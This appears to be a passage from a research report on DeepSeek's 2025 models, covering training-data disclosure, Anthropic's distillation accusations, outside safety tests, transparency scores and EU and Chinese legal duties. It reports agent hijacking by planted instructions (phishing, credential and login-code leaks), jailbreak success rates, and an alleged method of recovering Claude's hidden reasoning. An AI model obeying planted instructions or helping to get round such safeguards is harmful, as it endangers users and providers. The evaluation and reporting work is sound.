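| V3.1 long-text training | "Additional long documents" | Model card, August 2025 |
| DeepSeek's models in general | Public internet data and data licensed from companies | Training-methods document, September 2025 |
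| V3 pre-training | Plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added | R1 supplement, September 2025 |
| V3.2 sparse training | The same mix as the 128K-token phase for V3.1-Terminus | V3.2 report, December 2025 |
| V3.2 agent training | Bug reports from GitHub, prompts from the internet and synthetic tasks | V3.2 report, December 2025 |

DeepSeek's most specific statement about sources is in the R1 supplement, which says that it used "exclusively" plain web pages and e-books for V3's base model. This seems to conflict with the training-methods document of the same month, which lists licensed data as a second source. The e-books could be the licensed part, or the licensed data could have gone into other models, but there is no way to tell because DeepSeek named no book collections or websites. It is also unclear whether "plain web pages" covers the large amount of programming code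 in the corpus.

According to the supplement, some of the pages crawled for V3 contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model might have learned indirectly. DeepSeek wrote that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown phase", the last part of pre-training, when developers often use their best material, but it did not say when that phase began. V3's learning rate started to fall after 10 trillion tokens and reached its final level only for the last 167 billion, so the cooldown could be a third of the training or about one percent of it. DeepSeek's broader statement that it added no synthetic data covers all of V3's pre-training, but neither statement covers V3.1's long documents or any model's post-training.

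DeepSeek wrote that the distribution of the data for V3.2's sparse training was "totally aligned" with that of the data from Terminus's 128K-token phase. For V3.1, which Terminus updated, that phase had used 209 billion tokens. The sparse training used 943.7 billion, about four and a half times as many. DeepSeek either trained the model on the same documents several times or had a much larger stock of long documents in the same proportions. The difference matters for copyright and privacy because a model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training.

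DeepSeek wrote that the prompts for V3.2's agent tasks did not come from "actual user interactions". But it supplemented the search tasks with examples from its "existing helpful RL datasets", whose origin it did not describe. The training-methods document had said that a small portion of post-training data might draw on anonymized user input, so the statement about the agent prompts does not rule out user data elsewhere in V3.2's training.

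None of these documents gives a list of sources, the share of each language, the date collection stopped or the terms of any license. A cut-off date would help outsiders judge whether test questions were already online when DeepSeek gathered its text. Licensing terms would matter to companies that build products on the weights. NVIDIA's page for V3.2 lists both the collection method and the labeling method for the training data as "Undisclosed".

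### Accusations of training on rivals' models

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek did it openly when it trained its small models on R1's answers and V3.2 on the answers of its own specialist models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges across the three developers and attributed just over 150,000 of them, less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

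Anthropic described three kinds of request from DeepSeek. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce examples for training a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning. The third kind asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in alternative ways that would pass censorship. Anthropic attributed the requests to DeepSeek based on shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata, and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. It did not publish the logs.

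The 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, but they would be substantial for post-training. R1's main fine-tuning stage used 800,000 examples, and V3.2's agent training used about 85,000 tasks. The exchanges' effect would depend on how many DeepSeek kept and what it did with them, and Anthropic could observe only the requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made a second accusation. It alleged that DeepSeek had silently passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from a DeepSeek model. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July 2026, some 80 times the February figure. It said DeepSeek selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. It also said DeepSeek recovered Claude's full reasoning,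 which Anthropic normally shows only in summary, by saving the coded reference to the reasoning that comes with each answer and getting Claude to turn it back into text in a new session. Anthropic did not say how many of the exchanges were used for training and how many only served customers.

These exchanges, from July 2026, came too late to have influenced any of the 2025 models. The February accusation could concern V3.2, but Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's requests or name a model that benefited from them. DeepSeek did not identify the model that graded V3.2's answers against rubrics, which leaves open a connection to the accusation. But grading by rubric is common, and DeepSeek had used its own V3 as a judge in earlier work, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

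According to the September report, OpenAI had been drawing attention to such activity for longer, since early 2025, when the press first reported suspicions about R1. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. In September, a US cyber defense agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of "industrial-scale" distillation in an advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026).

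These accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. Its interests are a reason to want the underlying evidence, but not to dismiss the charge. Anthropic controls the servers that received the requests, so it is better placed than anyone except DeepSeek to know who sent them.

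DeepSeek's most direct answer on the subject was its denial to the referees of the R1 paper in 2025, before all of this. When Anthropic made its first accusation, TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment.

The Chinese government responded to the US advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees with that description of the technique, but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. The denial comes from a ministry, not from the company that would have the records.

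### Why the documents cannot settle the dispute

DeepSeek has published denials about V3's base model and R1, but no comparable statement about V3.1 or V3.2. According to the V3.2 report, the final model's training examples came from specialist models, but DeepSeek did not describe the data on which it first trained those specialists.

Testing the finished weights would do little to show whether DeepSeek deliberately distilled other companies' models. A DeepSeek model that phrases its answers like Claude or introduces itself as ChatGPT may have learned this from deliberate distillation or from web pages full of other models' answers. DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's training data contained such pages, and all its 2025 models descend from V3. The acknowledgment is plausible, and it means that accidental exposure could explain any such resemblance in the later models.

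A count of how many post-training examples each model wrote would be far more informative. DeepSeek came close for V3 by naming the models that wrote each kind of example. An independent auditor could check such a count for V3.2 against DeepSeek's stored data and Anthropic's logs, without either company having to publish them.

The compute estimates cover only the arithmetic in DeepSeek's own training runs. If Claude wrote or graded part of the training material, the estimates leave out the computation that Anthropic's servers did for that work.

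Anthropic argues that distillation also poses a safety risk. It wrote in September that, in its own research, distillation from a frontier model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges had little to do with those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards did not carry over. If that is right, a developer has to test whether a distilled model is dangerous, even when its training data looks harmless.

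## Outside tests and transparency scores for the 2025 models

Outsiders ran some of the safety tests missing from DeepSeek's 2025 releases. The US government and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, both published results that year. Researchers in the United States also graded DeepSeek itself on how much it disclosed and how it managed risk.

### The CAISI evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 and published its findings on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists four American models for comparison: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. Private questions are less likely to be in a model's training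 data.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' paid interfaces. This can be true only of the open-weight models. The DeepSeek results therefore describe a downloaded copy without the company's risk control system.

NIST's announcement gives only a few headline figures. Ticong and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* add others from the full report, but these figures are second-hand and so less certain.

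| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek result | US models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an attacker's planted instructions | R1-0528 | 12 times more likely, on average | Baseline | NIST |
| Trying to send out two-factor login codes when hijacked | R1 | 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Writing phishing emails when hijacked | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading US model) | Daily Security Review |
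| Answering overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Agreeing with misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| The same, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |

Agent hijacking is NIST's term for attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials. The 12-fold figure is a ratio, so it does not show how often the attacks worked. The less certain figures for R1 and V3.1 suggest that some attacks worked more than a third of the time.

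NIST's announcement gives a 94% jailbreak figure for R1-0528 but no separate figure for V3.1. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so V3.1 probably did no better overall. Ticong gives a range of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek without naming a model. This range does not match NIST's figure and may cover other models or types of request.

Hijacking matters more than jailbreaking to a business that runs these models. Someone who wants harmful answers from a downloaded model does not need a jailbreak. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, NIST acknowledged that its tests cover only jailbreaks by prompt and that people who host open weights themselves can get around the safeguards anyway. The 94% therefore shows how little effort an attacker needs to get past R1-0528's safeguards. Hijacking, by contrast, harms honest users who have no wish to weaken the model.

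CAISI measured political slant by asking the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, then calculating the average share of Communist Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, any slant came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. In a later test with more questions, NIST found that R1-0528's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, about the same as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST warned that these scores are not directly comparable with the September ones, so the higher figure is not evidence of a change.

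CAISI also tested V3.1 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to Ticong. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.1 scored 55% in CAISI's test, compared with the 66.0% that DeepSeek had published. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI attributed such gaps to differences in agent software, token budgets and tools, among other things. The American models scored between 63% and 67% in CAISI's setup, so comparing those scores with DeepSeek's own figure would wrongly suggest that V3.1 had caught up.

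### Objections to the study

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the open-model developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He wrote that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data exfiltration, and accused the government of sabotaging open research to protect corporate power. NIST did not allege in its announcement that DeepSeek had planted backdoors or spyware. The credential thefts it described happened in a simulation after testers had attacked the agents, and a model can be easy to hijack without any bad intent by its developer.

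Hartford's claims about the politics are better supported. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of international competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Results from three models by one company cannot support a conclusion that broad. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes another reaction, that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

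CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, CAISI said that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior. DeepSeek's own results for R1 without risk controls support part of the finding. CAISI later described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

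The choice of comparison models is a more serious problem. Only one of the four, gpt-oss, is open-weight. The other three run on their developers' servers, so the results can mix the effects of safety training and filters, as in DeepSeek's own comparison of R1 with closed models. CAISI's comparison is still a fair guide for a customer choosing between a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one. Gpt-oss is the better match for judging DeepSeek's safety training, but NIST's headline figures combine the American models. The study also included no other Chinese developer, so it could not show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were unusual in China.

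CAISI used a different pair of models to compare cost. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's level of ability and acknowledged that the two were not directly equivalent in cost.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI, which DeepSeek later commissioned to assess V4 Pro, launched a public monitoring platform in November 2025. It covers models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. These are close to the frontier risks DeepSeek had reportedly tested for privately. Concordia benchmarks both dangerous ability and safe behavior, and publishes a Risk Index for each area.

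Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, describes DeepSeek's models as a family and gives no scores for V3.1. The family's index rose early in the preceding year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax followed the same pattern, while the indexes for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. DeepSeek's models became more capable over this period, so the fall may mean that the newer ones refused dangerous requests more often. However, the summary does not break the change down into ability and safety or place DeepSeek's loss-of-control results in any of these trends.

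Concordia used StrongReject to test models' resistance to 31 jailbreak methods, with higher scores meaning stronger safeguards. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, so DeepSeek's models did not. This result fits CAISI's finding, and Concordia does not share the US government's interest in the outcome. But weak safeguards were common, with 60% of all the models scoring 80 or below. On SOSBench-Bio, 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth of the harmful biology questions.

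Concordia found that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. It also found that open-weight and closed models were similarly safe overall, though open-weight models did notably worse on biology. DeepSeek's models are open-weight and most are reasoning models, so these averages suggest that DeepSeek's own tests would have been most useful in biology.

Scores from different testers are hard to combine. The highest Cybench score for any model in Concordia's summary is 40.0. CAISI gave V3.1 the same score but gave GPT-5 74%, so the two organizations must have run the benchmark differently. The Shanghai laboratory's earlier tests don't help resolve this for V3.1 because they did not cover it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia launched a second version of its platform in July 2026.

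### What outside testers can replace

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it without filters, repeat the test later on an identical copy, and train it further to see what an attacker could obtain, all of which are impossible with a closed model. They can also try to make the model safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

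Pre-release testing is the main thing outsiders cannot replace. CAISI published its findings 253 days after R1 came out, 125 days after R1-0528 and 40 days after V3.1. In its first four weeks, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. By the time CAISI published, DeepSeek had replaced V3.1 twice, first with Terminus and then, just one day earlier, with V3.2-Exp. CAISI's 2025 study does not cover V3.2, though CAISI later evaluated V4.

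Outsiders also lack the training records and checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) that a developer saves during training, so they can measure a weakness in the finished model but can only guess at its cause. If V3.1 is easier to hijack than R1-0528, the cause could be its training data, the combination of two modes in one model, or rewards for finishing agent tasks. DeepSeek could test successive checkpoints to find when the weakness appeared.

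The same gap affects capability scores. Someone who has the training data can search it for benchmark questions and estimate how much memorization raised a score. Private benchmarks reduce the effect of memorization on new tests, but they cannot show which of DeepSeek's published scores it raised.

### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's index measures disclosure by developers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. They invited companies to report on their own practices. For DeepSeek and five others, they collected the information themselves, using AI agents to search for documents and checking each result by hand. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the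 exercise.

Stanford CRFM assessed DeepSeek's R1 model. It published a reason for each mark, and the marks add up to 32 out of 100.

| Group of indicators | R1's points |
|---|---|
| Training data | 5 of 20 |
| Compute | 4 of 9 |
| Training methods, organization and cost | 2 of 5 |
| Model information and access, including open weights | 5 of 8 |
| Capabilities | 2 of 4 |
| Risks | 1 of 5 |
| Safety measures in the model | 1 of 5 |
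| Release | 5 of 8 |
| Use, policies and effects after release | 7 of 36 |
| **Total** | **32 of 100** |

DeepSeek earned points for disclosing how much data it used, its use of synthetic examples, and the general methods and purposes of its filtering. It earned none for the sources of its licensed data, the proportions of languages and subjects, or the name of its web crawler. A user had asked for the crawler's name on the GitHub page of an earlier DeepSeek model and received no reply.

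DeepSeek got its compute points for disclosing the training time, the hardware, who owned the hardware and how GPU hours were divided among stages. It got no point for total compute because it had not published the total number of operations, and none for energy, carbon emissions or water. DeepSeek disclosed less about compute for V3.1 and V3.2, so both would probably have scored lower than R1 on compute.

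DeepSeek earned its only point in the risk group for listing the risks it considered. The point for risk evaluation requires a developer to test for most of those risks before release and publish numerical results with the model. DeepSeek published R1's safety results almost eight months after the model, which is enough to explain why it didn't earn that point.

DeepSeek earned a point for open weights on the same scorecard because anyone can download R1 for free. A company can publish a model's weights in full without testing the model or disclosing its dangers. The index counts every indicator equally, so this point counts as much as the one DeepSeek received for a product roadmap, which was based on a line in V3's announcement promising "multimodal support", the ability to handle material such as images as well as text.

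DeepSeek could easily have earned some of the missing points. A company can earn one point by disclosing that no outsider tested its model before release, and another by disclosing that it sets no explicit risk thresholds. DeepSeek made neither disclosure. Such disclosures are useful to readers, but because a company can earn points by admitting that it has not done safety work, the total does not measure safety.

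Stanford's score may also be slightly too low. Stanford gave DeepSeek no points for describing protections in its own products or for recommending protections to other developers, and recorded no information on the recommendations. But the *Nature* supplement, which Stanford cites for other indicators, covers both in its account of the risk control system. Counting them would raise the total to 34.

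The average company scored about 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Wan and colleagues placed DeepSeek in a middle group that averaged 36, along with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A company that publishes its weights can evidently document the rest of its work too, but DeepSeek's low score was typical of the most influential open developers.

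### The AI Safety Index

DeepSeek fared worse on an index that grades safety practices as well as disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to June 3, and gave letter grades in six areas. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. DeepSeek received an F, with a score of 0.47. Only Mistral scored lower, at 0.33.

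| Area | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D | B+ |
| **Overall** | **F (0.47)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

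The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws. All three Chinese companies received failing grades. DeepSeek did worse than the other two on current harms, where the institute noted its poor results on safety benchmarks. It also hadn't published a safety framework, a policy setting out which risks a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

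DeepSeek's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) fell to an F from a D in the previous edition. The evidence ended on November 8, before V3.2 came out, so the F is not necessarily a judgment on that model. Since the previous edition, the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. Three other companies' grades also fell.

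The index also reflects the institute's own priorities. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. The index has no separate indicators for open weights or detailed training methods, both of which helped DeepSeek in Stanford's assessment. A company that releases weights will also struggle on the indicator for preventing users from training safeguards away.

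The institute relies mostly on public information and acknowledges that this makes it difficult to tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Private tests like those DeepSeek reportedly ran would not have raised the company's grade. The survey let companies describe unpublished work and included six questions on outside testing before release. Z.ai responded, but DeepSeek did not.

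## What law and DeepSeek's own commitments required, and the V3.2 document of April 2026

Stanford and the Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek on what researchers think a developer ought to disclose, but its legal duties were much narrower. Neither Chinese nor EU law required DeepSeek to publish safety test results for V3.1 or V3.2. EU law does require a public summary of the training data, although DeepSeek may have until August 2027 to produce it. A voluntary promise that DeepSeek made in December 2024 covers the missing safety information most clearly.

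### Filing and publication in China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, as a general chatbot can, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

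A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The service should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

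If DeepSeek followed this procedure for its chat service, it gave the regulator refusal rates that it never published. The law does not require it to publish them, so the lack of safety results in its release documents is not a sign that it broke Chinese law. The figures might be of little use to people who download the weights, because a company can meet the targets with its filters switched on, and R1's results with and without filters were very different.

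Chinese law requires some disclosure. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which also cover algorithms that generate content, require a company to publicly explain the basic principles, purpose and main workings of its algorithm. The 2023 measures also require it to state which users and purposes its service suits. Neither set of rules requires a company to publish test results. DeepSeek's training-methods document of September 2025 looks like a response to the 2022 requirement, which would explain why it is so general.

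DeepSeek posted that document on September 1, 2025, the day China's labeling rules took effect. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that companies must now attach both visible and hidden labels to AI-generated material. Working from the draft rules, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explained that hidden labels sit in a file's metadata and that companies would submit material about their labels during algorithm filing or a security assessment. The rules therefore added to what DeepSeek had to show the regulator. The public could learn from the labels that a machine had produced a text, but not how the developer had trained or tested the machine.

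### The safety commitments of December 2024

DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, the month V3 came out. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares them with the commitments that mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul that May. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety structures. The Chinese text also has a line on suitable safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul text puts more weight on red lines, with each company to define risks it will not accept and plan what to do if a model reaches them.

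DeepSeek may have kept its promise to test. It said in September 2025 that it carries out red-team testing, and the press reported private tests for frontier risks. It is harder to say that DeepSeek kept its promise of transparency. Singer describes both sets of commitments as promoting transparency toward governments and the public about the risks of models, and the V3.1 and V3.2 documents contain nothing about risks. DeepSeek did publish capability scores and some limitations, such as V3.2's weaker knowledge of the world, which a lenient reader could count as openness. Its clearest act of compliance in 2025 was the R1 safety report, though the report came late.

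The commitments are self-regulation, so falling short of them is not an offense. But they have some official weight, because CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Singer points out that the same alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

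### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, including providers based outside the EU that offer models there. Under the usual test, given in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. V3's pre-training alone used more than thirty times that much compute.

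| Duty | Applies to open-source models? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No, unless the model poses systemic risk | Authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No, unless the model poses systemic risk | Those companies |
| Copyright policy | Yes | No duty to publish the policy |
| Summary of training content | Yes | The public |
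| Testing, risk assessment and incident reports | Only if the model poses systemic risk | Mainly the European Commission |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. V3.2 probably qualifies, since DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License and described the architecture in detail. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *DeepSeek*, its analysis of the company, that such models are exempt from the duty to prepare technical documentation.

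The exemption does not cover copyright or the training summary. According to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025), developers need a "robust copyright policy" and a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, written on an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the summary is required for all general-purpose models on the EU market. The template has fields for the names of large public datasets and for the websites a developer crawled most heavily. DeepSeek has published neither for the V3 family.

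A developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Pinsent Masons explains, in an analysis written with DeepSeek in mind, that Article 51(2) presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The V3 family's known training used at least 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3.2 would have reached the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if the uncounted work, mostly post-training, had used another 5.5 × 10²⁴, about one and a half times the compute of V3's entire pre-training. DeepSeek described the post-training budget as more than 10% of the pre-training cost, which suggests a share well below 150%. DeepSeek may have left the specialist models out of that figure, so the estimate is uncertain, but V3.2 was probably below the threshold. The Commission can still classify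 a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it meets other criteria in the Act.

### When the training summary is due

Developers have more time for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* gives August 2, 2027 as the deadline for publishing the summary for those models. The later deadline clearly applies to V3, R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528. DeepSeek released V3.1 nineteen days after the cut-off and V3.2 four months after it.

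The deadline for V3.1 and V3.2 depends on whether they are new models or later versions of V3. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a developer's further training after one large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. DeepSeek built all its 2025 models on V3's pre-training, so it could reasonably argue that V3.2 is a version of a model it released in December 2024, and that the summary is not due until 2027. This resembles the argument that an update needs no new report, but it is stronger for the summary than it was for safety testing, because most of the text in V3.2's training data came from V3. The argument would not work for V4, which has a different size and architecture.

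DeepSeek does not appear to have published a summary early. In late April 2026, its *Transparency* page offered technical reports and model cards, but no summary of training content. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for summaries from all developers when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted a summary as missing only if the model did not have the 2027 deadline. An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summaries either.

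### Enforcement in late 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. That changed on August 2, 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's main powers:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** test a model, or have someone else test it, and demand the access needed to do so.
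- **Article 93:** order a company to meet its duties, reduce risks, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
- **Article 101:** fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fine is capped at €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A company can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers. Recall is a weak remedy for open weights because an order to DeepSeek would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

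The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these included developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the weights, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release.

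The Commission did not name the companies. Cornelißen reports that most of the requests went to firms not already in informal contact with the AI Office. DeepSeek could be one of them, but no public evidence shows that it received a request. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### The V3.2 Technical Documentation

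DeepSeek (2026) published the seven-page "DeepSeek V3.2 Technical Documentation" on April 17, 2026, four and a half months after it released the weights. The document is mostly short tables, followed by about a page of text on data. The cover gives an "updated date" of January 6, 2026. DeepSeek may have finished the text in January and posted it in April, or one of the dates may be wrong.

The first tables repeat what was already public about V3.2's architecture, size and input limit. DeepSeek lists open-source repositories and its API as the two distribution channels.

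DeepSeek entered "N/A" under "model dependencies", although the architecture entry describes V3.2 as the product of continued training. The document gives no reason, but DeepSeek may have taken the field to mean other companies' models, or it may regard V3.2 as a version of V3 rather than a new model built on it.

Under the entry on acceptable use, API customers must follow DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the model, DeepSeek refers only to the MIT License, so in practice they have no acceptable use policy. DeepSeek describes V3.2 as suitable for "everyday use", such as answering questions and general agent tasks, and names no use for which it is unsuitable.

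The text on data applies the general statements of the September 2025 training-methods document to V3.2 by name, including the one about a small portion of user input in later training. The passage on licensed data is identical to one that Stanford CRFM had quoted in its assessment of R1.

The document leaves out details that DeepSeek had published earlier, including the list of material it filters from its training data, the specialized safety data and red-team tests it described in September, and the specialist models described in the V3.2 report. The document also has no compute figure, token count, list of datasets or safety section.

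### Resemblance to the EU form

The document's layout closely resembles the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) offers the form as an easy way for signatories to compile their technical documentation. Of the 15 table fields in DeepSeek's document, 13 have the same names as fields in the form, including unusual ones such as "Technical means for model integration". Under the form's instructions, a company writes "N/A" for dependencies if the model has none, and for required hardware if it offers the model through an API. DeepSeek wrote "N/A" in both fields.

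The form marks each field as meant for authorities, for companies that build on the model, or for both. DeepSeek filled in mainly the fields meant for those companies:

| Field in the EU form | Meant for | V3.2 document |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Both | Question answering and general agent tasks |
| Kinds of system the model can be built into | Both | Nothing |
| Required hardware and software | Companies that build on the model | "N/A" for the API; otherwise a pointer to the Hugging Face card |
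| Origin of the data | Both | Public, licensed and some user data; no mention of synthetic data |
| Steps of the training process | Authorities | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Authorities | Nothing |
| Measures against bias in the data | Authorities | Nothing |
| Training compute | Authorities | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Authorities | Nothing |

DeepSeek therefore probably used the form, or something based on it, as a template. This is an inference, because the document does not mention the EU, the AI Act or the Code. DeepSeek is also not among the signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, and neither are Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Meta.

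If the inference is right, DeepSeek prepared documentation that the open-source exemption probably made optional, while the training summary, which the exemption does not cover, was still missing. It may have wanted a record before enforcement began in August. Publishing details of the model's architecture and use also helps show that V3.2 meets the conditions for the exemption.

Even a complete form would not have made V3.2's compute public, because authorities receive the compute, energy and token figures only on request and must keep them confidential. The form also has no field for safety test results, which the Code covers in a separate chapter that applies only to models with systemic risk.

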